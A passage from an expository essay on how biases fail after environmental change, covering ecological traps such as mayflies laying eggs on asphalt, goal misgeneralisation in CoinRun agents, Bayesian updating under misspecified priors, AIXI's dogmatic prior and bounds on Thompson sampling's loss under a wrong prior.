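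Dry asphalt polarised the light by about 31 per cent and wet asphalt by about 51 per cent. Kriska and colleagues argue that a road can attract mayflies more strongly than the creek does. Ripples disturb the polarisation of light from a creek, and some light comes back up through the water polarised vertically, which weakens the horizontal signal. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so its signal isn't weakened in this way. Their measurements support this explanation, but they compared counts only between the sheets, not between the road and the creek.

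The cue was imperfect even before there were roads. Natural asphalt seeps trapped water insects in the Pleistocene, probably for the same reason, but seeps were rare. Kriska and colleagues also cite earlier work on water insects that land on a surface, find it unsuitable and leave. They saw no such second check in the six species they studied. A mayfly that made this check would lose a little time over real water but save thousands of eggs on a road. Comparing the check's effects in the two environments is how we identify a wrong-environment failure.

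### Beetles, bottles and the standard for a trap

Animals often use cues to make decisions, but when humans suddenly alter an environment, a formerly reliable cue may no longer predict a good outcome. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) calls this situation an evolutionary trap. It can involve any kind of decision, such as what to eat or whom to mate with. An ecological trap is the special case in which the decision is where to live.

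A well-known trap involves the giant jewel beetle of Western Australia. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported that males tried to mate with squat brown beer bottles called stubbies. They suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and the way its small bumps reflected light, both of which resemble a female's. In a field test quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), they set out four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. A total of six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists removed it. Elsewhere, another male stayed on a bottle while ants bit him.

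Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, set two requirements for showing that a trap exists. Animals must like the bad option at least as much as the other options, and those that choose it must survive or reproduce less well. The trap is called an equal-preference trap if they like both options equally and a severe trap if they prefer the worse one. The mayflies clearly meet the requirement about reproduction, and they lay on both asphalt and water, so the road is at least an equal-preference trap. The beetle test is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it included no females for comparison and didn't measure lost offspring, although Robertson and Blumstein write that males ignored fertile females nearby.

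They also report that the manufacturer later removed the bumps and that the males went back to females. If the account is right, it suggests that the bumps were part of what attracted the males. KUNC adds that the breweries made the change for the beetles' sake, but gives no source.

Robertson and Blumstein found 594 papers on traps and related ideas. Of these, 43 met both requirements and covered species whose conservation status was known, and together they documented traps for 100 species. About half of these species were threatened, compared with 12 per cent of birds, 20 per cent of mammals and 41 per cent of amphibians. Robertson and Blumstein point out that biologists may study rare animals more, so this doesn't establish that traps endanger species. But the papers do show that traps affect more than a few unusual insects. For example, turtle hatchlings crawl towards street lamps and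 away from the sea, and songbirds settle in large nest boxes where they raise fewer young.

### The agents that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels whose layouts varied but whose coin was always at the right-hand end. The coin was the only source of reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

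In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, so the data could not favour either. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. The mayflies on the road fail in a similar way. Their mating dance and egg-laying flight above asphalt are the ones they perform above water, and the only thing missing is the water. (Pretrained models sometimes make a related mistake with altered images.)

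According to Langosco and colleagues, this kind of failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the change, and some substitute goal must coincide with the real goal in training but differ from it afterward. Even when both conditions hold, which goal the agent learns depends largely on its inductive biases, and a substitute will often be easier to learn than the real goal.

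An agent in a maze experiment showed such a bias. It learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. "Find the yellow thing" and "find the line" would have earned the same reward in training, so the agent's preference for colour over shape must have come from somewhere other than the reward.

An agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident, so the failure rate must be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent. According to the study, the small difference is plausibly due to better survival, since an agent that avoids lava and monsters passes more coins. Langosco and colleagues' agents also did somewhat better than the baseline they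 computed for an agent that cannot see the coin.

More varied training reduced the failure. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more often when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with a coin anywhere. These agents are good controls because they learned the same game with a bias formed under slightly different conditions, and they did better after the change.

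A little variety in training isn't always enough, however. In another maze, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location instead of the cheese itself until the region was quite large. Going to the corner sometimes failed in training, but it worked well enough that the agent kept doing it. The 2023 study instead let its agent keep learning in the test levels without reward information. That agent turned back for coins in places where the standard agent stayed stuck.

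### When frequencies, payoffs or rules change

A bias can also become inaccurate while every cue keeps its meaning. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Keys looked and worked the same in both sets of mazes, but the agent's habit of collecting them all was suited to mazes where keys were scarce.

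When payoffs change, a learner may get what it expects and still be worse off. Sweetness still indicates sugar, but *Evolution of the polycrisis*, a review of traps in animals and humans, lists overconsumption of sugar in sugar-rich surroundings as a human trap. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) put laboratory spider mites through ten generations of selection on their choice of host plant. The mites chose cucumber over tomato at both the start and the end, but by the end this choice had become maladaptive. Mortier and Bonte describe this as a trap that emerged from adaptation, which means a payoff can change because the animals themselves have changed.

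In other cases the same action has a new result, as with the altered ladders in Dubey and colleagues' video game. Robertson and Blumstein describe how restored gravel beds below dams attract salmon to spawn, but the dams restrict the flow late in the season, so the water gets worse and more of the young die. The salmon can recognise good gravel, but laying eggs in it no longer leads to a summer of clean water.

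A single change can fit more than one of these conditions. Poachers kill Andean bears in high-quality habitat, so the habitat's payoff has fallen, going there has a new result, and signs of good habitat no longer indicate safety. The choice of description matters because different descriptions suggest different remedies. A conservation manager can stop the poaching or keep the bears out, and Robertson and Blumstein list both.

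### Situations with no earlier counterpart

In the cases so far, the learner's model included the right possibilities but gave them the wrong probabilities or values. Sometimes the model leaves out a possibility entirely. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning deals almost entirely with what the economist Frank Knight called risk, which can be assigned a probability, rather than uncertainty, which can't. A Bayesian learner, for example, needs a list of hypotheses before it can assign them probabilities. One of the paper's examples is self-driving cars that faltered at traffic lights being carried in the back of a trailer.

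The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. He held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. A learner could try to do this by reserving some probability for "something else". That prevents an infinite loss when something else happens, but it doesn't help the learner decide how to respond, because the "something else" hypothesis doesn't predict any particular event. To at least this extent, Lehman and colleagues' point holds despite Friedman's objection.

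A learner usually treats a new thing like the familiar thing it most resembles. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes how animals tend to respond to novel food or predators in ways that used to work. National Geographic (2013), in an article on a review of traps by Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih, mentions albatrosses that peck at bright plastic floating on the sea. Pecking at bright floating objects used to bring them food.

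Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, model an animal that can approach a new object, avoid it or ignore it. Approaching something bad is a mistake, but so is avoiding or ignoring a good new food. Biologists are less likely to notice when an animal misses food this way, because no animal dies. Ignoring something new can also be fatal, as it is for island animals that ignore an introduced predator.

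### Other agents that exploit the bias

In matching pennies, one player secretly chooses heads or tails and the other guesses which, with one unit at stake. If the first player chooses heads 60 per cent of the time, they break even on average against an opponent who guesses at random. Once the opponent notices the bias and always guesses heads, the first player loses an average of 0.2 units a round. If they chose heads 90 per cent of the time, they would lose 0.8.

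Most environmental changes are unrelated to the learner's bias, so they make it inaccurate only by chance. An opponent, however, looks for the bias and changes its behavior where the bias is strongest. If the learner merely replaces one predictable habit with another, the opponent changes its behavior again.

In the study that explained the mayflies' bias, Kriska and colleagues also suggest that biologists could use it to observe or capture a whole swarm, which a few square metres of shiny black plastic would attract. More generally, as Lehman and colleagues note, organisms are part of one another's environments, so a new behaviour in one species creates a new situation for others. A bias can therefore become inaccurate even if the climate, soil and food stay the same.

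### Changes that do no harm

In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. They spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes. Lehman and colleagues cite them as evidence that evolution produces organisms able to thrive in situations far outside those in which they evolved. The mussels' success suggests that a large change of environment does not always make a strong bias fail.

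Zebra mussels attach themselves to hard surfaces and filter food from fresh water. The Great Lakes were new to them but had plenty of hard surfaces and food. Ecologists call it "ecological fitting" when a species establishes itself in a new place with traits that evolved elsewhere. An intake pipe is as artificial as an asphalt road, but it gives mussels a real hard surface with water flowing past, whereas the road only resembles water to a mayfly. To predict whether a bias will fail, one therefore has to compare the two environments in the respects the bias depends on, because how different they look to a human is a poor guide.

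Zebra mussels are also a selected example, because animals that die on arrival mostly go unnoticed. Famous invaders therefore show that evolved biases can still work after a move, but not how often they do. Even when an invader's biases suit its new environment, its arrival can make the biases of native animals inaccurate. Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005) argue in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* that invasive species can alter environments so much that native animals' normal ways of deciding stop being adaptive.

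Other changes are harmless because they leave the best choice the same. The bandit agents of Wang and colleagues coped with new payouts as long as the link between the two arms did not change. Similarly, suppose a forager must choose between two paths, and the path with more birds has led to food 99 per cent of the time. If that falls to 60 per cent, with food on the other path the rest of the time, a forager that still expects 99 per cent will on average be about 1.7 bits more surprised per trip than one that expects 60. But it loses no food through its bias, because following the birds is still the better choice. It would start to lose food only if the figure fell below 50 per cent.

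The divergence can therefore overstate or understate the practical harm of a wrong expectation. A forager whose forecasts were almost perfect may still die from eating one poisonous berry. The divergence measures how inaccurate a bias has become, but judging whether that matters also requires knowing the payoffs. The harm also depends on how long the learner has to learn, and a change in that time alone can make a bias harmful.

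### How fast the environment changes

If a learner revises its bias, a change harms its predictions only until the revision is complete. Suppose the confident and cautious foragers each need $r$ red berries to notice that colour is no longer informative. Compared with the cautious forager, the confident one saved about 0.10 bits on each berry before the change and loses about 1.6 bits more on each of the $r$ berries after it. Its total loss is lower only if the cue had worked for more than about $15.5r$ berries. If noticing takes 20 berries, red must have been a good sign for at least 310.

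Whether a change is fast therefore depends on the learner. If a cue fails once in a thousand berries, a forager that notices within 20 berries can treat it as stable, but relying on it is risky for a forager that needs 200 berries to notice.

When the environment changes too fast for a learner to follow, the learner does better to treat the changes as noise. Suppose that red berries are 99 per cent safe on half of all days and 50 per cent safe on the others, with nothing to show which kind of day it is. A forager that can't keep up does best to expect the average, about 75 per cent. Compared with knowing each day's true rate, this adds an average of 0.28 bits of prediction error per berry, while expecting 99 per cent every day adds 1.16 bits.

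An inherited bias can change through learning within an animal's lifetime or through natural selection over generations, but both can be too slow. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that selection often can't keep pace with changes humans cause, and that some traps leave no chance to learn because the animal makes the decision only once in its life. For example, a mayfly that has laid all her eggs on a road can't choose a better site for them afterward.

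Selection also works by removing animals, so a population shrinks while it adapts. Schlaepfer and colleagues (2002) warn that a trap can cause extinction if the population falls below a critical size before it has adapted. Suppose a population of 10,000 can't recover once it falls below 100. If the trap halves the population every generation, the population has seven generations to adapt, compared with 44 if the trap removes a tenth each generation.

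The kind of change also affects this race. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) presents a model in which traps are more likely to cause extinction when existing habitat gets worse than when people add a new bad habitat beside the old one. A plausible reason is that an added trap leaves the good habitat in place, so animals with a slightly different preference still have somewhere to breed. In the model, rapid evolution also has considerable potential to rescue populations, which may help explain why so many species persist in landscapes that people have drastically altered. But some populations don't adapt in time. Robertson and Blumstein cite a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly that a trap wiped out.

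## Why some wrong biases are corrected by experience and others persist

A learner that follows Bayes' rule will correct a wrong prior if the prior gave the truth some probability and the learner both lives long enough and keeps receiving relevant evidence. If any of these conditions fails, the wrong bias can last a lifetime, even though the learner updates correctly at every step.

### How fast updating removes an error

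Suppose a forager believes that either 99 per cent or 50 per cent of red berries are safe. It thinks 99 per cent is a thousand times more likely, but the true figure is 50 per cent. A poisonous berry is fifty times as likely if the figure is 50 per cent, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of that figure by fifty. Each safe berry roughly halves those odds.

On a logarithmic scale, a poisonous berry adds 5.6 bits of evidence for the truth and a safe one subtracts about 1. The average is 2.33 bits per berry, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for expecting 99 per cent of berries to be safe when only 50 per cent are. The divergence therefore measures both how much a wrong expectation worsens predictions per observation and how quickly evidence builds up against it. Odds of a thousand to one against the truth amount to about 10 bits, so the forager overcomes them after about five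 berries on average.

This limits the total damage to predictions. If the prior gives the truth probability $w$, a Bayesian predictor's extra surprise over its whole life is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. The probability it gives to any sequence of observations is a weighted average over its hypotheses, so it is at least $w$ times the probability under the true hypothesis. For this forager the limit is about 10 bits, however many berries it eats.

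### When the prior rules out the truth

A Bayesian's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the future differs from the past, as long as the prior gives the actual environment some probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) credits this grain-of-truth condition to Kalai and Lehrer.

An environment in this sense includes all its changes, so "the lever always pays at 0.9" and "it pays at 0.9 for a thousand pulls and at 0.2 afterwards" are two different hypotheses. If the lever does change in this way and a learner considers only constant rates, the learner's estimate is roughly the average of everything it has seen, and it takes another 1,333 pulls after the change to fall to 0.5. A learner that had given this particular change a probability of one in a million would need about ten pulls.

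If no hypothesis is true, the posterior usually settles on the least bad one. Robert Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions it concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For example, suppose a learner is sure that a lever pays out with probability either 0.9 or 0.2, but the true probability is 0.5. The divergence is 0.74 bits for 0.9 and 0.32 bits for 0.2, so the learner moves towards 0.2. If it starts with even odds and sees 50 wins and 50 losses, it favours 0.2 by about three trillion to one, and more data makes it more certain of this false value.

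The hypothesis that predicts least badly can still lead to a bad choice. If a safe alternative gives a reward of 0.4, this learner abandons a lever that gives 0.5 and gets 0.1 less per step from then on.

A learner with a large set of hypotheses may take very long even to settle on the least bad one, or may fail to. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, fitted curves with a model that assumed every data point was equally noisy, when about half had no noise at all. Standard Bayesian methods put much of their probability on needlessly complicated curves and predicted poorly, although a simple curve in the set would have predicted well. The proposed repair raises each likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less.

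A grain of truth is hardest to guarantee when the environment contains other learners. An agent predicting a rival that is also predicting it needs a hypothesis that includes the rival's model of the agent, which in turn includes a model of the rival, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues describe idealised agents that meet the condition, but they say that meeting it is challenging for any non-trivial set of models.

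### When the learner runs out of time

An agent whose prior gives the truth some probability (a "grain of truth") is guaranteed to correct a wrong bias only in the long run. If a lever that used to pay at a rate of 0.9 now pays less, an agent might keep pulling it while comparing the old rate with the true new one. The number of pulls it needs to reach even odds between the two is roughly its initial log odds in favor of the old rate, in bits, divided by the average evidence per pull, also in bits.

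| New pay rate | Evidence per pull | Pulls needed from 1,000 to 1 against | Pulls needed from 1,000,000 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.97 bits | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 bits | 14 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 bits | 156 | 311 |

An agent that gets only 100 pulls can overcome a million-to-one bias in favor of a lever if the lever has become terrible, but it will probably never notice if the lever's chance of paying out falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

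A small change can also lose an agent more reward in total than a large one. Suppose a safe alternative yields a reward of 0.85, and the agent starts with odds of a million to one against the lever having changed and switches when the odds are even. If the lever has fallen to 0.2, the agent loses 0.65 on each of about ten pulls, or 7 units in total. If it has fallen to 0.8, the agent loses only 0.05 per pull, but over about 311 pulls this adds up to 16 units.

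### The lever the agent never tries

All these agents keep pulling the lever, so they keep learning about it. This is also how the overconfident agent with the Beta(18,2) prior learned to stop pulling a bad lever.

The opposite error, an estimate that is too low, can persist. An agent might have a Beta(2,18) prior from an environment in which a lever paid about 10 per cent of the time. The lever now pays 0.9 on average, and a safe alternative pays 0.5. If the agent is greedy, it chooses the option with the higher estimate, so it always takes the safe alternative and never learns that the lever has improved. It loses an average of 0.4 per step indefinitely, although about twenty pulls would raise its estimate to 0.5 and would themselves pay more than the alternative.

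Greed is only part of the problem, because a far-sighted agent that also considers what it could learn from a pull may still avoid the lever. Under the Beta(2,18) prior, the chance that the lever's reward rate is above 0.5 is only about one in 26,000. Even if a single pull revealed the exact rate, the agent would expect that knowledge to add only about a millionth of a unit of reward per remaining step, while it would expect to give up 0.4 units by making the pull. Unless it has more than about 380,000 steps left, correct reasoning from this outdated prior leads it never to pull the lever.

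### Hot stoves and helplessness

Experience can create this kind of pessimism as well as fail to remove it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. In their models, learners that repeat what has worked come to avoid risky or unfamiliar options, even when these are at least as good as the alternatives.

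Underestimates last longer than overestimates when agents abandon options that seem worse, because they stop collecting evidence about them. Suppose many agents with neutral priors try a lever that wins with probability 0.5, which makes it exactly as good as the safe alternative, and each leaves for good once its losses outnumber its wins. Half of them leave after one pull, 92 per cent have left after 100 pulls, and all would leave given unlimited time. Every agent that leaves falsely believes the lever is worse than the alternative. Agents with early luck overestimate the lever, but this makes them keep pulling it, and later results correct the mistake.

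The cat's avoidance of the stove lid is a good bias while the lid stays hot. When the stove cools, the bias no longer fits the environment, but the cat won't discover this because it keeps avoiding the lid.

Learned helplessness may be a more general form of the same problem, in which an animal stops trying anything. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, gave electric shocks to dogs in a harness. Some dogs could end the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received shocks of the same length that they could not end. The researchers later put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to jump, but most of the others simply endured the shock. Because both groups had received the same shocks, the difference must have come from whether they could control them.

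Huys and Dayan (2009), in *A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control*, interpret helplessness as a prior about control. The animal has learned that its actions make little difference, and it applies this belief in a new environment. The belief was accurate in the harness and saved effort, but in the box it gives the animal no reason to try jumping.

This reading also explains why one lucky escape may not be enough. Suppose a dog thinks the odds against having control are a thousand to one. If it had no control, one jump in five would coincide with the end of a shock by chance. Each successful jump therefore multiplies the odds of control by five, and the dog needs five successes before it thinks control is more likely than not. Some helpless dogs did cross the barrier once and then went back to enduring the shocks. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968), Seligman, Maier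 and Geer used a leash to drag such dogs over the barrier repeatedly. This gave the dogs the evidence they had missed because of their bias, and they eventually began to jump by themselves.

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman revised part of this account. They argue that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock and that animals instead learn to recognize when they have control. If so, the passivity is closer to a built-in bias than a learned one. It still persists for the same reason, since a dog that doesn't jump can't discover that jumping works.

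### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a wrong bias can persist even in an agent with a very broad prior and a long life. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives some prior probability to every computable environment, so it never starts by ruling out the true one if that one is computable. It picks the actions with the highest expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less. It needs more computation than any real machine could provide.

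The proof constructs a prior that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule:

1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for selecting actions, such as "do nothing". Let $\xi$ be an ordinary prior mixture of all the computable environments.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives it a reward of zero for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
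3. Build a new prior that gives $\nu$ a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.
4. Let the agent follow $\pi$. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it then observes, no observation favours either, and the weights never change.
5. Compare the agent's options. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of an option is a weighted average of future rewards. Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. If following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, the agent's best action is to go on following it.

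With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent keeps following a policy $\pi$ that yields an average reward of 0.02 per step, even if another policy would yield nearly 1. It deviates from $\pi$ only when it expects almost no reward from it, since it then has little to lose.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can keep a Bayesian agent pulling any lever, or repeating any loop of actions, that gives more than a trivial reward. In a task that rewards correct guesses about the next binary digit, it can make AIXI get only a third of the digits right, while random guessing gets half right. But AIXI does well at this task if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then has no effect.

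The same prior would barely hurt a learner that only makes predictions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the ordinary mixture still has about a hundredth of the total weight, so the new prior adds at most 6.7 bits of surprise over the learner's lifetime. An agent with this prior, however, may lose almost all the reward it could have earned, because it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but can remain wrong about those it avoids.

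The construction is artificial, and Leike and Hutter say that such priors should count as unnatural, though they add that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. Beliefs of a similar form are easy to imagine. Foragers who believe that all mushrooms are deadly, for example, never eat one, so none of them dies from eating one. The lack of deaths fits their belief, but they would see the same thing if every mushroom were harmless.

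Even without a dogmatic prior, a Bayesian agent may stop exploring too soon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents a result by Laurent Orseau known as the "good enough effect". An agent can earn a reward of 1/2 per step by staying where it is, or give up that reward for a while to explore a path. After the path has led nowhere for some time, the agent stops trying it because it expects further attempts to lose more reward than they gain. If the path later opens and leads to a reward of 1 per step, the agent never finds out and keeps earning half of what it could.

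### What exploration can repair

Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it, avoids some of these failures. Leike proved that its expected shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero in every environment that the prior gives some probability. The proof covers a version that keeps each draw for a whole effective horizon, the number of steps after which further rewards hardly count.

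With the dogmatic prior and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred is an environment without the threatened punishment, and the agent then acts as if the punishment did not exist. Sooner or later it departs from $\pi$, and any reward it receives afterwards refutes the threat. More generally, if a drawn environment predicts too much reward, the agent pursues that reward, and the disappointing results count as evidence against that environment. A draw that predicts too little reward may teach the agent nothing. But the true environment always has some chance of being drawn, and acting on it brings better rewards than the pessimistic hypotheses predict.

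This guarantee holds only if the prior has a grain of truth and the agent carries out each test for long enough. If a good reward lies at the end of a ten-step path, an agent that turns back after nine steps may learn nothing about it.

The guarantee also doesn't protect an agent from mistakes that it can't undo. In one of Leike's examples, an agent chooses between an action that leads to a reward of 1 forever and one that leads to 0 forever. If nothing indicates which is which, no agent can be sure of avoiding a loss that grows with every step. An agent that chooses wrongly technically behaves optimally from then on, because every policy is equally worthless in the bad state. Leike therefore adds a recoverability condition that an agent can regain most of the available value after a mistake. If this condition holds and the agent's discounting of future rewards is well behaved, Thompson sampling's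 average regret per step goes to zero. The foragers' environment may fail this condition, since some mushrooms may really be deadly.

A Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally without added exploration in environments where it can always get back to every state and the next observation depends only on the current state and action, if it looks further ahead as time passes. If it always looks the same distance ahead, a dogmatic prior can trap it even in these environments.

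Exploration may also take too long or lose too much reward. An agent with the Beta(2,18) prior that used Thompson sampling would pull the lever only when it drew a pay rate above 0.5, so its first pull would come after about 26,000 steps on average. An example adapted from Leike shows how exploration can lose reward even when the prior is right. One lever always pays 0.99, and one of a hundred others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the 0.99 lever and has a regret of 1. Thompson sampling tries about fifty levers before it finds the best one and has a regret of about 50.

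Thompson sampling also doesn't try every useful action. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a problem with twenty levers, four of which never gave much reward but could quickly reveal which lever was best, like the informative lever in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Thompson sampling never pulled these four, even with the correct prior, because none of them was the best lever in any environment it could sample. A method that took into account the information from each pull chose them first and, with the correct prior, collected far more reward than any version of Thompson sampling.

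### How much a wrong prior can cost Thompson sampling

The results so far concern either particular priors or very long lives. Simchowitz and colleagues' bound instead covers any wrong prior over a fixed number of steps. Compared with Thompson sampling under the correct prior, the expected loss is at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B,$$

where $H$ is again the horizon and $B$ the largest possible gap between two levers' average payouts. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the same measure of the difference between the two priors as before. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

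The square comes from multiplying two factors that each grow with $H$. Two agents with different priors but the same history each act on a single draw from their beliefs, so the chance that they act differently is at most the distance between those beliefs. Averaged over the histories that actually occur, this distance is at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$, although some histories push the beliefs further apart than the priors were. Over $H$ steps, the chance that the agents' histories ever diverge is therefore at most $2H \cdot \mathrm{TV}$. If they diverge, the agent with the wrong prior can lose at most $B$ on each of $H$ steps, or $HB$ in total. Multiplying the chance of divergence by this loss gives the bound, $2H^2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}$.

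To show that the square is sometimes unavoidable, Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a problem with far more levers than steps. One ordinary lever, chosen at random, gives a reward of nearly 1, and the other ordinary levers give nothing. A special lever has a small probability $\epsilon$ of being the best of all. Otherwise its reward is small, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary lever is the good one.

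With the correct prior, the agent tries the special lever with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each step, in case it is the best. It almost never is, but pulling it reveals the good lever, so the agent earns nearly 1 on every remaining step. A pull at step $h$ therefore gains about $H-h$. Summing $\epsilon(H-h)$ over all steps gives an expected gain of about $\epsilon H^2/2$.

The wrong prior differs only in giving the special lever no chance of being the best, so the total variation distance is $\epsilon$. Ruling out this one unlikely possibility stops the agent from ever trying the special lever, so it earns almost nothing by guessing among the others. The loss is about $\epsilon H^2/2$, a quarter of the upper bound when $B = 1$.

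### Whether performance "degrades gracefully"

Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that performance "degrades gracefully" as the prior becomes less accurate, which is true of small errors. They contrast Thompson sampling with a method that always pulls one particular lever if its prior gives that lever any chance of being the best. An arbitrarily small change in the prior can completely reverse that method's behaviour, but it can change Thompson sampling's expected reward only slightly. This limit on the change in reward holds for priors of any shape and any number of levers.

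However, it is informative only for very small errors. No wrong prior can cost more than $HB$, because the agent can lose at most $B$ on each step. The bound is below this obvious limit only if

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B < HB, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \mathrm{TV} < \frac{1}{2H}.$$

The table shows what this means for a prior with a total variation distance of 0.001, with $B = 1$.

| Horizon | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss | Bound is informative if TV is below |
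|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

Priors that look similar can be much further apart than this. The distance between the neutral Beta(1,1) prior and the mild Beta(3,1) prior is about 0.38, so the bound is informative only for a horizon of one pull. The distance between Beta(18,2) and Beta(2,18) is almost 1, so the bound is never informative. If the prior excludes a kind of environment that occurs one time in a hundred, the distance is at least 0.01, and the bound is informative only for horizons under 50 steps.

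The loss can be small even when the bound is uninformative. The problem that nearly reaches the bound is, in Simchowitz and colleagues' words, "rather contrived", and most priors will do less damage. But "gracefully" describes the loss when the prior is almost right. A major change of environment can make the prior badly wrong, and the theorem then doesn't rule out a large loss. The theorem also measures loss only relative to Thompson sampling with the correct prior. In the experiment with twenty levers, both versions missed the informative levers, and the bound doesn't include the reward they both lost.

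Azizi, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Simple Regret Minimization*, proved a related result for cases in which only the final choice matters. Their example is a website that tests designs on a limited number of visitors before adopting one. Dark designs have usually done better, so it makes sense to favour them until there is evidence against them. If the test has $n$ rounds, a wrong prior lowers the expected quality of the chosen design by at most $2n \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$. The bound grows with $n$ rather than $n^2$ because the loss occurs only once, in the final choice. A single choice can lose at most $B$, so this bound too is informative only if $\mathrm{TV}$ is below $1/(2n)$.

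These bounds are most useful for meta-learning, where a system can reduce the distance by training on more tasks. In the cases that Simchowitz and colleagues analyse, the number of tasks sufficient to bring the distance below $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. If the horizon doubles, the distance must fall to a quarter to keep the bound on the total loss the same, and that takes sixteen times as many training tasks. These calculations assume that the training tasks come from the distribution the system will face later. After a shift, training on more tasks from the original environment fits the prior more closely to a distribution the system no longer faces.

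## When evolution and meta-learning fix a behaviour instead of leaving it to be learned

A strong enough bias leaves an animal or agent with nothing to learn. A mayfly chooses where to lay her eggs by instinct and gets no chance to learn from a bad choice. A rat, by contrast, tries new foods in small amounts and avoids the ones that make it ill. Biologists have long asked why natural selection produces instinct in one case and learning in another, and engineers face the same question when they train agents on many tasks. The answer matters when the environment changes, because an agent can't correct a fixed behaviour within its lifetime.

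### Reliable experience and a fixed best action

Learning is often thought to evolve in environments that change. The biologist David Stephens argued in *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning* (1991) that the timing of the change also matters. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion as being that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. If the best food is the same in every generation, an animal born with an instinct for it doesn't have to learn what to eat. Learning doesn't help either when the best food changes unpredictably from day to day, because yesterday's best food doesn't predict today's.

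Dunlap and Stephens (2009) tested this idea on fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. They varied the fixity of the best action, meaning how consistently the same action is best, and the reliability of experience, meaning how well a fly's own experience indicates which action is best.

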